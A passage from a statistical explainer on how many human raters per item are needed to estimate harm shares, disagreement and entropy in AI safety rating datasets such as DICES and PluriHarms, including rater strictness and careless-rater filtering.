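variance = [4(K − 2) · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² + 2D(1 − D)] / [K(K − 1)]

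The first term comes from how much one rater's answer changes that rater's chance of disagreeing with a stranger. Someone in a minority of 20% disagrees with 80% of people and someone in the majority disagrees with 20%, so it matters a good deal which kind of rater the project happens to draw. The second term comes from the chance element that remains in each single pair. At p = 0.2 and K = 10, D is 0.32 and the variance is (32 × 0.0576 + 0.4352)/90 = 0.0253, for a standard error of 0.16. Other values are:

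| Raters (K) | Standard error at p = 0.2 (D = 0.32) | Standard error at p = 0.5 (D = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Going from 5 raters to 100 cuts the error to about a fifth at p = 0.2 and to less than a twentieth at p = 0.5. In an evenly split population (p = 0.5), people on either side disagree with half of the others. The first term of the variance is then zero, which leaves 0.5/[K(K − 1)], so the standard error falls almost in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/√K.

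The curve of D against p shows why. It is an arch that is flat at its top, where p = 0.5. If the true share is 0.5 and the sample gives 0.4, D moves only from 0.50 to 0.48. The arch is steep at p = 0.2, where a sample share of 0.1 moves D from 0.32 to 0.18. Near the top, the error in D is twice the square of the error in the share. Since the error in the share shrinks as 1/√K, the error in D shrinks as 1/K there.

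The most contested items are the easiest to recognize as contested, even though their shares are the hardest to measure. A disagreement score is hardest to estimate for items with a modest minority. Its standard error is largest at a split of about 85 to 15, where it is roughly 0.5/√K, the same as the standard error of an evenly split share. *Sampling for Microsatellite-Based Population Genetic Studies* found this pattern in genetics, using samples of various sizes from ants, albatrosses, squirrels and kakī, a wading bird of New Zealand. Estimates of diversity were much more precise for highly diverse genes, and they improved little beyond 15 to 20 individuals. For genes with little diversity in simulated populations, the estimates still varied widely with 100 individuals.

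### Entropy with few ratings

Entropy is too low on average for the same reason as the plug-in disagreement rate. Its curve is also an arch, so a share that is too far from 0.5 lowers the result by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. Suppose the true share is 0.2, where entropy is 0.72 bits, and two samples give 0.1 and 0.3. Their entropies are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.68. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions (2022)* derives the size of the shortfall for M possible labels as approximately

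(M − 1) / (2K) nats

A nat, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, equals 1.44 bits. With two labels, the entropy shortfall is about 0.14 bits at K = 5 raters, 0.07 at K = 10 and 0.04 at K = 20, where the maximum entropy is 1 bit. With five labels and five raters, the shortfall is 0.58 bits and the maximum is 2.32.

The Miller–Madow correction adds the shortfall back. Since the number of labels with any support in the population is usually unknown, it uses the number of labels that appear in the sample. A 4 to 1 split then goes from 0.72 to 0.87 bits, but a 5 to 0 split shows only one label and stays at zero. How well this works depends on the item:

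| True split | True entropy (bits) | Average uncorrected, K = 5 | Average with Miller–Madow, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 80–20 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 90–10 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The correction removes most of the bias for an even split. For a 90–10 split it removes less than half, because most samples are unanimous and get no correction. It can also raise the estimate for a 3–2 split to 1.12 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two labels.

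The correction can instead use the number of labels on the form. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator (2025)* describes this as Miller's original correction, meant for cases where the number of possible labels is known. Adding 0.14 bits to every item, unanimous or not, brings the average for the 90–10 split to 0.46 bits, almost exactly the true value. But it also gives 0.14 bits to items that nobody in the population objects to, and a harm dataset may contain thousands of them.

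No simple formula avoids this trade-off, because the next terms of the correction depend on the unknown shares (*Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences*, 2023). *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities* (Lande, 1996) made the same comparison for ecologists and found that an unbiased estimate exists for Simpson diversity but not for entropy. Another approach is to add imaginary ratings before the calculation. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) reports that this can help greatly, but that a poor choice of imaginary ratings can be worse than no correction. For example, with one imaginary rating for each of two labels, five unanimous ratings give an entropy of 0.59 bits, whereas the uncorrected estimate is zero, which is correct if the population is unanimous.

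For one item, random error is usually a bigger problem than bias. Away from an even split, the standard error of entropy in bits is approximately

|log₂((1 − p)/p)| · √(p(1 − p)/K)

The first factor is the slope of the entropy curve. At p = 0.2, the standard error is 0.8/√K bits, or 0.18 bits with 20 raters, which is five times the bias. At p = 0.5, the slope is zero and the standard error is about 1/K bits, or 0.05 bits with 20 raters. As with disagreement rates, the bias matters most in averages over many items, because adding items does not reduce it.

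Bias is also harmless for some uses. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability (2026)* compares entropies calculated from five model answers each, and notes that the correction cancels out of a difference unless the number of distinct answers changes. If every item has two possible labels and the same K, the Miller–Madow correction also doesn't change how conversations rank by disagreement. Entropy and the disagreement rate give the same ranking, since both depend only on how many raters chose the less common label. With two labels, the corrected disagreement rate can therefore replace entropy and avoid its bias, so entropy is mainly useful when a project has to compare its results with others that use it.

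### The risk of missing a minority

If a share q of the population objects to an item, the probability that none of K randomly chosen raters objects is (1 − q)^K. When 10% of people object, this probability is 59% with five raters and 35% with ten. Getting it below 5% takes 29 raters. In a dataset of 1,000 such items with five raters each, about 590 items would receive no objections.

| Share who object | Risk that 5 raters all miss it | Risk that 10 raters all miss it | Raters needed for a risk under 5% |
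|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The last column is close to 3 divided by the share. Statisticians also use this rule in reverse. If none of K raters objects, the true share of people who object is probably below 3/K. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples. If 45% of the population objects, a sample of five raters will still include no one who objects 5% of the time, so five unanimous "not harmful" ratings rule out little more than a majority who object.

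A single "harmful" rating among 29 could be a misclick, so it is weak evidence that a minority objects to the item. If a project requires at least two such ratings, it needs 46 raters to have a 95% chance of getting them when 10% of the rater population would call the item harmful. One "harmful" rating in 29 also gives only a rough estimate of the minority's size, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1% to 17%.

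These risks matter more for harm than for most labelling. A photograph that one person in ten misidentifies does little damage to a dataset, but a response that one user in ten finds threatening may be exactly what a safety team is looking for, and majority labels would miss it regardless of the number of raters. Whether a project should pay for 29 ratings per item to find such responses depends on how many it expects and what it would do about them.

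### More labels, and scores from 0 to 100

Suppose the form offers "harmful", "unsure" and "not harmful". Each label's share still has variance p(1 − p)/K, so the half-widths in the first table apply to each label separately. The errors are linked, however, because a rating that goes to one label can't go to another. If two labels have shares p₁ and p₂, the gap between them has variance

[p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / K

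If 50% of all possible raters would label an item harmful and 30% would label it not harmful, a sample of 20 raters measures that 20-point gap only to within about 38 points, so the sample will often rank the two labels in the wrong order.

The total error, meaning the sum of the absolute errors in all the shares, grows with the number of labels raters can choose from. With K raters and M equally popular labels, it is on average about 0.8 · √((M − 1)/K). With 20 raters, this is about 0.18 for two labels and 0.35 for five. Reducing the five-label error to 0.18 takes about 80 raters. Splitting "harmful" into several degrees of severity therefore requires more ratings for the same accuracy, unless the project merges the degrees again before using them.

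If only the average matters, scores from 0 to 100 need no more raters than an evenly split yes-or-no question. The variance of the average is σ²/K, where σ is the standard deviation of individual raters' scores and K is the number of raters. If σ is 25 points, the 95% half-width is 22 points for 5 raters, 11 for 20 and 5 for 100. The largest possible σ is 50, which occurs when half the raters answer 0 and half answer 100, and only then are the half-widths as large as those of an evenly split yes-or-no question. A project that has to estimate σ from the same five scores should multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, which widens the half-width from 22 points to 31.

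The usual estimate of σ² divides by K − 1 instead of K, which makes the same correction as the one for the disagreement rate. If the scores are only 0 and 1, the corrected disagreement rate is exactly twice that estimate.

An average score doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A conversation can average 50 because every rater gives it a middling score or because half are appalled and the rest see nothing wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of polarization, and *Are we chasing ghosts? (2026)* examined how the error in one such measure, calculated from the histogram of ratings, depends on the number of raters. The error fell only marginally after about 20 raters, the number the researchers recommend as sufficient for a reasonably reliable estimate. Some variability remained however many raters they used, and they suspect it is noise in the datasets.

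The number 20 appears often, in genetics as well as here, and deserves some suspicion. Error falls as 1/√K with K raters, so it never abruptly levels off. The curve looks flat after 20 only because the first few raters remove much more error than later ones. For an evenly split share, 20 raters still leave a half-width of 22 points. That makes 20 a sensible number where such a margin is acceptable, but too few to tell 55% from 70%.

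### From a tolerance to a number of raters

A project can turn the formulas around. For a share with a 95% half-width of t, the number of raters is

K = 3.84 · p(1 − p) / t²

If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe assumption for estimating a share. For a disagreement rate, an 80–20 split is safer, though the worst case, near 85–15, takes about 8% more raters. Estimating the entropy of an 80–20 item with a half-width of 0.1 bits takes 246 raters, the same number as estimating its share with a half-width of 5 points, because at that split each point of error in the share changes the entropy by 0.02 bits.

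The table below gives K to the nearest whole number for one item with randomly drawn raters. A tolerance of 10 points means 0.10 for a share or a disagreement rate, and 10 points of average score on the 0–100 scale. Entries below about 20 are rough because they rely on the same approximation as the Wald interval. A project with so few raters should report Wilson intervals for its shares. The 95% applies to each item separately, so in a dataset of 1,000 items, about 50 will miss the tolerance even with the K listed. An average over those 1,000 items would need far fewer raters per item.

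| 95% tolerance | Share, 50–50 item | Share, 80–20 item | Disagreement rate, 50–50 item | Disagreement rate, 80–20 item | Average score, σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | 246 | 28 | 355 | 96 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 61 | 14 | 89 | 24 |
| ±15 points | 43 | 27 | 10 | 40 | 11 |
| ±20 points | 24 | 15 | 7 | 23 | 6 |
| ±30 points | 11 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

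## What datasets with many ratings per item show

Few datasets have enough ratings per item to test how small groups of raters behave. If 100 people have judged a conversation, a researcher can draw five of them at random, measure how much their answers differ from those of the other 95, and repeat this many times. Homan and colleagues examined several such datasets and found that even these have too few ratings per item for reliable significance tests between models.

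### How the researchers chose items and raters

DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, has two parts. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took both from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. Statisticians call this a crossed design, meaning that the same raters judge every item. The researchers then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for instance because they had finished suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation. For DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States each judged some of 990 conversations, and every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. (The released data contain about 73 per conversation, but that includes 13 raters whose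 work the researchers rejected.)

Each DICES-350 rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule covers many kinds of harm, but one mistaken "yes" is enough to make a verdict wrong. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

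The conversations in DICES-350 are far from typical chatbot use. They started from attempts to provoke the chatbot, and the researchers chose about half from conversations previously labelled "safe" and half from those labelled "unsafe". Of the 36,400 overall verdicts, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also uses a crossed design, but with prompts instead of conversations. The researchers asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a question about trafficking children marked the top. To create the prompts, the researchers had a language model rewrite 5,692 existing prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0, then searched the 62,612 results for a varied set with many borderline cases. They aimed to draw 64% of the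 prompts from the three middle levels and 2% from the two extremes. Human scores varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided raters was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

ChaosNLI (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) has 100 ratings per item but isn't about harm. Raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one part of it, ChaosSNLI, which has 1,514 items from an older dataset with five ratings each. Nie and colleagues picked the items on which only three of those five raters had agreed. Some of these items weren't very contentious. For example, 90 of 100 new raters agreed that a boy who sells fruit from a street cart is a street vendor. If 90% of people hold that view, exactly three of five raters will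 express it about 7% of the time, so picking items this way from thousands is bound to include some like this one.

Two other datasets have many raters but fewer ratings per item than their descriptions suggest. In *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which reports the same number of participants from the same eight world regions, reports that each person rated 40 texts, including five control questions. Across the 4,554 items that Korn and Welty count in the dataset, that works out at roughly 33 to 38 ratings per comment, or four or five from each region if the researchers spread the regions evenly. Korn and Welty's description of the items as "each labeled for offensiveness by 4,309 raters" suggests thousands of ratings per comment. The D3CODE researchers also looked for comments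 likely to evoke disagreement. The Stanford toxicity data have 17,280 raters but only five ratings per comment.

| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Same raters for every item | Items chosen on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after filtering) | yes | attempts at provocation, half with an "unsafe" label |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 60–70 | no | attempts at provocation, at three levels |
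| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 | yes | mostly middle levels of harm |
| ChaosSNLI | 1,514 sentence pairs | 100 | no | 3-to-2 splits in older ratings |
| D3code | 4,554 comments | about 33–38 | no | comments likely to divide people |
| Stanford toxicity | 107,620 comments | 5 | no | |

Choosing divisive items increases the number of raters needed for two reasons. The population's shares are closer to an even split, where each share is hardest to measure. The items are also more alike, so telling them apart takes more precise measurements.

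### Simulating smaller groups of raters

Aroyo and colleagues intended DICES partly for simulating the smaller numbers of raters that most projects use. The procedure, called subsampling, goes as follows:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the share of "unsafe" ratings, and a number of raters K.
2. For one item, draw K of its ratings at random, using no rating twice.
3. Compute the statistic from those K ratings.
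4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results.
5. Do the same for the other items and average the standard deviations.
6. Repeat everything for other values of K and plot the average spread against K.

With a crossed design, the analyst can draw new raters for each item or use the same K raters for all items, as a project with a fixed panel would. The spread of any one item is the same either way, but averages over the dataset vary more with a fixed panel because a few strict raters can raise the "unsafe" shares of many items at once.

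The plot nearly always falls to a low level, but part of that fall is an artefact. Suppose 120 people have rated an item and 72 of them, or 60%, call it harmful. There is only one way to draw all 120, so the spread at K = 120 is exactly zero, even though a different 120 people would give a somewhat different share. The variance in the plot is too small by a factor of (120 − K)/119. The same effect reduced the error for the company with 40 contract raters, but that reduction was real because the company cared only about its own 40 raters.

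| Ratings drawn (K) | Spread in the plot | Standard error with new raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.9 points | 15.5 points |
| 30 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 120 | 0 | 4.5 |

The plot is nearly right up to about 10 raters, but becomes steadily more misleading beyond that. A project needs 96 raters to get a standard error of 5 points, but a reader of the plot would conclude that 54 are enough. Comparing each small group's share with the share among all 120 raters has the same flaw, because the small group is part of the 120.

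An analyst can correct for the limited pool of raters by comparing groups that share no raters. The analyst repeatedly draws two separate groups of K raters, computes the statistic in each, and records the difference. After many draws, the root-mean-square difference divided by √2 estimates the standard error with K new raters. Each group's share of "harmful" ratings still varies too little because the pool is limited, but a "harmful" rating drawn into one group is unavailable to the other, which pushes the two shares apart. These two effects cancel exactly for shares. For majority labels, the analyst can count how often the two groups choose different labels.

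Two separate groups can each contain at most half of an item's ratings, so the largest testable K is 52 in the filtered DICES-350 data, 50 in PluriHarms and ChaosSNLI, about 30 in DICES-990, fewer than 20 in D3code, and 2 in the toxicity data. Estimates for larger K require either extrapolating with the rule that error falls as 1/√K or drawing ratings with replacement. Drawing with replacement works well for shares if the pool is large, but the repeated ratings slightly lower the disagreement rate and the entropy.

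### What became stable at 25 ratings in ChaosSNLI

Gruber and colleagues used subsampling to test whether a fixed annotation effort is better used on more items or more ratings per item. Their results favour more ratings per item, but the stability they measured was not that of the items' label shares.

The researchers fitted a model in which every sentence pair has one true label that raters can only partly recover. The model estimates how votes typically divide for each true label. For example, pairs whose true label is "neutral" get about 79% neutral votes. The researchers used these estimates to calculate borders, the vote splits at which the model switches from one label to another. If a pair has votes for only "neutral" and "contradiction", the model labels it a contradiction once about 30% of the votes are for "contradiction". The researchers then resampled the items and ratings 50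 times to see how far the borders moved.

With 1,000 items, the borders moved a lot at 5 ratings per item and were quite stable at 25. More than 50 ratings brought little further improvement. With 100 ratings per item, 100 items gave noticeably steadier borders than 50, and 500 items gave almost the same borders as the full dataset. Two tests used 5,000 ratings each. In the test with 1,000 items rated 5 times each, the borders were unstable. In the test with 50 items rated 100 times each, they still varied a good deal from sample to sample, but on average they were close to the original borders.

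The borders are estimated from the whole dataset, so 1,000 items with 25 ratings each supply 25,000 ratings to place them. A single item's share is estimated from only 25 ratings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 points for an even split, so this result doesn't show that 25 ratings are enough to settle an item's distribution. The levelling-off after 50 ratings may also be partly an artefact of sampling. If the researchers drew 50 of each item's 100 ratings without repeats, the part of the variation that comes from the raters would look 29% smaller than it is.

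### Reliability from the differences between items

A team planning a new dataset has no pool of 100 ratings to draw from, but it can still estimate K if it knows how much items differ in their true shares. Pandita and colleagues needed this information for a simulator they used to study how to compare two models on a fixed budget. They described each dataset by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for how a set of shares varies from item to item, with one positive parameter for each label. Dividing a parameter by the sum of all the parameters, A, gives the average share of that label. A determines how tightly the items cluster around the average. Items all divide raters in much the same way when A is large, but when it is small, some are almost unanimous one way and some the other.

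This gives a short formula for reliability. Take one label, and let m be its average share. Under the Dirichlet distribution, the true shares vary between items with variance

m(1 − m) / (A + 1)

The sampling variance of one item's share is p(1 − p)/K. Averaged over the items, this comes to

m(1 − m) · A / [(A + 1) · K]

The second quantity is A/K times the first. Reliability is the first divided by the sum of the two, so nearly everything cancels:

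reliability = 1 / (1 + A/K) = K / (K + A)

A is therefore the number of ratings at which half the variance between observed shares is real and half is sampling error. A reliability of 0.8 takes 4A ratings and 0.9 takes 9A. The first preprint of *Forest vs Tree*, from August 2025, gives these parameters:

| | DICES | D3code | Stanford toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | 5.22, 0.86, 2.75 | 6.08, 2.88 | 1.37, 1.33 |
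| Their sum (A) | 8.83 | 8.96 | 2.70 |
| Reliability with 5 ratings | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Reliability with 10 ratings | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Ratings for reliability 0.7 | 21 | 21 | 6 |
| Ratings for reliability 0.8 | 35 | 36 | 11 |
| Ratings for reliability 0.9 | 79 | 81 | 24 |

Under these fits, ranking the DICES conversations by how many people object to them would be unreliable with five ratings per conversation, because almost two-thirds of the variance in the observed shares would be sampling error.

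The toxicity data seem to need only a third as many ratings because the comments differ more from one another, not because their raters agree much more. The true shares have a standard deviation of 26 points among the toxicity comments and 15 points for "unsafe" among the DICES conversations, so the same sampling error distorts the ranking less in the toxicity data. At a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in an item's share is 13 points in the toxicity data and 7 in DICES. High reliability therefore doesn't guarantee a small error, and a project that needs accurate shares should set K by the error it can tolerate.

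In an invented dataset closer to ordinary chatbot traffic, 2% of people object to each of 90 conversations and 50% object to each of another 10. A is then about 2, and eight ratings per conversation give a reliability of 0.8. Those ratings easily separate the contested conversations from the rest, but they measure the share of objectors in a contested conversation only to within about 35 percentage points, as they would in any other dataset.

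### The Spearman–Brown formula

The same result has been in use since 1910, when Charles Spearman and William Brown independently worked out how the reliability of a test grows with its length. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of an average of K ratings is

K·r / [1 + (K − 1)·r]

Under the Dirichlet distribution, r = 1/(A + 1). Putting this into the Spearman–Brown formula gives K/(K + A) again. For DICES, r is only 0.10, but 35 raters together reach a reliability of 0.8. Wong and Paritosh complained about this gap between the reliability of a single rater and that of the group.

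The Spearman–Brown version is more general because it requires only r and raters whose errors are independent, not a Dirichlet distribution. It also works for scores as well as labels. In PluriHarms, for instance, measured features of the prompts explain 27% of the variance in individual scores. Differences between prompts must account for at least about that much, so r is probably 0.27 or higher, and 11 raters or fewer should reach a reliability of 0.8. DICES needs 35, even though both teams looked for divisive items. PluriHarms may need far fewer because a score from 0 to 100 carries more information than a choice of three labels, and because Li and colleagues also kept some prompts at every level of harm.

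A project can estimate A from a pilot. It randomly splits each item's ratings into two groups of K, calculates the share in each group, and correlates the two sets of shares across items. If the correlation is R, then A = K(1 − R)/R. A small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If the true A is 9, then 200 items with two ratings each give a correlation of about 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, so estimates of A from 5 to 32 would be unsurprising. With 20 ratings per item, the range narrows to about 7 to 11, but the pilot needs 4,000 ratings instead of 400.

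### Borrowing information from the other items

A also helps a project that can't afford more raters. Suppose four of five raters call a DICES conversation unsafe. The observed share is 80%, but the average for the dataset is 31%, and under the fit few conversations have a true share as high as 80%. A better estimate lies between the two. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The best weight for the observed share turns out to be the reliability:

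estimate = [K/(K + A)] · observed share + [A/(K + A)] · dataset average

With K = 5 and A = 8.83, the estimate is 0.36 × 80% + 0.64 × 31%, or about 49%. This is the same as adding A imaginary ratings, split in the same proportions as the whole dataset. Agresti and Coull's quick interval always adds four imaginary ratings, whereas here the data determine both how many are added and how they split.

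If the fit is right, shrinkage reduces the error substantially. With five raters, the observed share has a typical error of 20 points, and shrinkage reduces this to 12. Recording the dataset average of 31% for every conversation would give a typical error of 15 points. In general, observed shares are less accurate than the dataset average until K exceeds A. Shrinkage reduces the error as much as adding A raters per item would, which for DICES is almost nine.

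These are averages over all conversations, and shrinkage makes the estimates for unusual ones worse. If 95% of people consider a reply unsafe and all five raters say so, the estimate is only 56%. That is the highest estimate five raters can produce, so a safety team looking for replies above 80% would never find one. If every item has the same K, shrinkage leaves the ranking by share unchanged, so it can't help a team that only wants to know which conversations draw the most objections.

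### How far to trust the fitted numbers

The parameters fitted to DICES imply average shares of 59% "safe", 10% "unsure" and 31% "unsafe", compared with observed shares of 60%, 6% and 33%. The fit is close for the two main labels but too high for "unsure". The Dirichlet distribution also gives all three labels the same reliability at any given K, which is doubtful because whether someone answers "unsure" may depend more on the person than on the conversation.

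With parameters like those for DICES, the model's distribution of "unsafe" shares has a single peak around its average. The real conversations could form two clusters, since the researchers deliberately mixed ones labelled safe with ones labelled unsafe. K/(K + A) would still hold as long as A matched the real variance between items, but shrinking every conversation's share towards a point between the clusters would be a poor idea. The model also treats raters as interchangeable. Pandita and colleagues used models with separate levels for individual annotators in their 2026 work on reproducibility, which also uses DICES.

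The toxicity figure is the least certain because it comes from comments with five ratings each. Five ratings are enough to estimate A if the calculation allows for sampling error. If the calculation treats the five-rater shares as exact, it counts sampling error as real differences between comments, and A comes out too small. In that case, a fitted value of 2.7 would correspond to a true value of about 10, and a reliability of 0.8 would take about 42 ratings instead of 11. Correcting the same mistake in DICES would only raise A from 8.8 to about 9.6, so the apparent threefold difference between the two datasets may not be real.

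Pandita and colleagues revised the paper before its publication in 2026, so anyone reusing the parameters should take them from the final version. The values describe only items chosen in the same way. The 35 ratings for DICES, for example, apply to conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and a random sample of a company's own traffic could have a very different value of A.

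## Errors that more ratings per item do not remove

The formulas for sampling error assume that the K raters are a random sample of the right population, that they answer carefully, and that the question on the form measures what the project is meant to measure. If one of these assumptions fails, extra ratings don't remove the resulting error. Suppose 60% of a contractor's raters call the conversation about the barking dog harmful, but only 50% of the chatbot's users would. If the raters' share is used to estimate the users' share, the typical error is 24 percentage points with 5 raters, 15 with 20 and 11 with 100, and no number of raters brings it below 10. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, because it narrows around 60% as raters are added.

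### Strict and lenient raters

Some people call far more things harmful than others do. This matters when a project averages over items, for example to report what share of a model's responses people consider harmful. If the same five people rate everything and happen to be strict, they push the estimate for every item upward, and averaging doesn't cancel the errors. For a single item, differences in strictness add no further error, because p(1 − p)/K already covers every reason two randomly drawn raters might answer differently.

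To measure the effect, split each rating into four parts: the overall average, the item's departure from that average, the rater's strictness, and a residual for everything else. In a crossed design, the average of all the ratings contains N item effects, K rater effects and N × K residuals. If these are independent, the variance of the dataset-wide harm rate is

item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

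Adding items does nothing to the rater term. Take illustrative variances of 0.02 for items, 0.02 for raters and 0.17 for the residual. They add up to 0.21, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when 30% of answers are "harmful". If the same five people rate 350 items, the variance is

0.02/350 + 0.02/5 + 0.17/1,750 = 0.00415

The standard error is about 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. Differences in strictness account for 96% of the variance, so having the same five people rate 3,500 items would only lower the standard error to 6.3 points. If each of the 350 items gets five fresh raters instead, strictness averages out over 1,750 people:

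0.02/350 + 0.02/1,750 + 0.17/1,750 = 0.00017

The standard error is now about 0.013 with the same number of ratings. A crossed design would need about 189 raters and 66,000 ratings to reach the same standard error.

These variances are plausible for harm ratings. The item variance is close to the one implied by the fit to DICES. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted a model with a separate effect for each rater and each conversation to the 101,286 verdicts in both parts of DICES. They found that raters differed in strictness about as much as conversations differed in how unsafe they seemed.

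Most projects fall between five raters and 1,750. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a version of the formula for tables with gaps, in which each person rates only some of the items. When people share the work equally, the rater term is the rater variance divided by the number of people, whatever K is. For 350 items with five ratings each, this gives:

| Number of raters | Items per rater | Standard error of the harm rate |
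|---|---|---|
| 5 | 350 | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 35 | 2.4 |
| 175 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,750 | 1 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain from a larger rater pool comes from the first few dozen people. Unequal workloads undo part of that gain because the busiest raters dominate the average. If five of 50 people do half of the work, the pool is equivalent to only about 18 people with equal workloads, and the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.6 points. Capping the number of items per person is an easy safeguard. For projects that can't afford a large pool, Homan and colleagues similarly recommend having each rater judge fewer items and using more raters per item.

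Analysts often miss this error because they treat all ratings as independent. For the five people who rate everything, that gives a 95% margin of about 2 points when the real one is about 13. Owen shows that resampling single ratings at random makes the same mistake. His alternative draws raters and items separately, with replacement, and keeps the ratings that the drawn raters gave the drawn items. This slightly overstates the variance in large tables, though any such estimate is rough with only five raters. The mistake also affects comparisons between models. Pandita and colleagues found that these need larger budgets when the calculation accounts for each rater's ratings across items.

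### What a crossed design is good for

A crossed design, in which everyone judges the same 350 items, shows how strict each rater is. Each rater's rate of "harmful" answers reflects their strictness plus a chance error of only about 2 percentage points. With the variances above, most raters' rates would lie between 2% and 58%, too wide a spread to be due to chance. If each person judged a single item, nobody could tell a strict rater from a harmful item. Having 50 people judge 35 items each is a reasonable compromise, because the chance error in each person's rate is then about 7 points, half the standard deviation between raters.

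Estimates of strictness let a project calculate an accurate standard error and adjust the ratings of items that happened to get unusually strict or lenient raters. They can't show whether five raters are strict as a group, because that requires comparing them with other people.

A fixed panel ranks items slightly more reliably than fresh raters do, because a strict panel raises every item's share without changing the order. With the variances above and K at 5, the ranking's reliability is 0.37 with a fixed panel and 0.34 with fresh raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) estimated rater and residual variance separately for crowd ratings of dialogues, with about five raters per dialogue. It counted both as error in a dialogue's score, which is appropriate when different people rate different dialogues.

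### Careless raters

Random answers look like differences of opinion. Suppose a share c of the ratings are coin tosses between "harmful" and "not harmful". Two random ratings of an item are both careful with probability (1 − c)², and they then differ at the true disagreement rate D. Otherwise at least one is a coin toss, and they differ half the time. The observed disagreement rate is therefore, on average,

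(1 − c)² · D + [1 − (1 − c)²] / 2

K doesn't appear in this formula, so adding raters only makes the estimate of the inflated rate more precise. If 10% of ratings are coin tosses, an item on which all careful raters agree has a disagreement rate of 0.095 instead of zero. The rate for an 80–20 item rises from 0.32 to 0.35, and the rate for an evenly split item stays at 0.50. Careless ratings therefore raise the disagreement rate most on items where people agree, and these are most of the items in many harm datasets. A project that can estimate c, for instance from control questions with undisputed answers, can solve the formula for D.

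Careless raters don't always answer at random. If 10% of raters mark everything "not harmful", a true "harmful" share of 60% is measured as 54%. The effect of carelessness also depends on the design of the form. In DICES-350, one "yes" among 16 questions makes the verdict "unsafe", so a rater who clicks at random looks extremely strict.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) from DICES-350. If all 19 had clicked at random, keeping them would have added about 15 points to the "unsafe" share of a conversation that nobody else objected to. The researchers timed every rating and calculated how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of the 120-second median. They also looked for people who gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, whose data include the same conversations, list an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as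 another warning sign. They inspected suspicious raters' answers by hand before removing anyone.

Removing raters because they often disagree with others is risky, since it can also remove people who sincerely hold a minority view. Suppose 12 of 123 raters object to a type of joke that the rest find harmless, and a filter removes six of the 12 for disagreeing too often. The share of objectors falls from 10% to 5%. Hiring ten times as many raters and applying the same filter would give 5% again, with a narrower interval.

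*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common filters and found that many were about equally good at identifying careless raters, but some removed far more sincere dissenters than others. With most filters, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without identifying careless raters more accurately. The filters worked much better on simulated raters who clicked randomly than on those who always gave the same answer. Real careless raters were mostly hard to distinguish from good ones by their answers. The few that the filters could reliably identify tended to repeat one answer, so filters designed to detect erratic answers target the wrong behavior.

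It is safer to judge raters by evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as impossibly fast answers or failed control questions. A project should also report the share of each label before and after filtering. If removing 15% of the raters changes the harm rate by several percentage points, the choice of filter matters more than collecting many more ratings.

Asking people to rate the same items twice also helps, because it compares raters with themselves. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues had 19 people rate some of the same conversations again after four months. Eleven changed at least ten answers, and one of those changed 3,199. Since there were 990 conversations with 25 questions each, that person gave a different answer at least 12.9% of the time. The other eight changed fewer than ten. They may have been very consistent,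 rated few conversations in both rounds, or clicked the same answer every time.

### Who is in the pool

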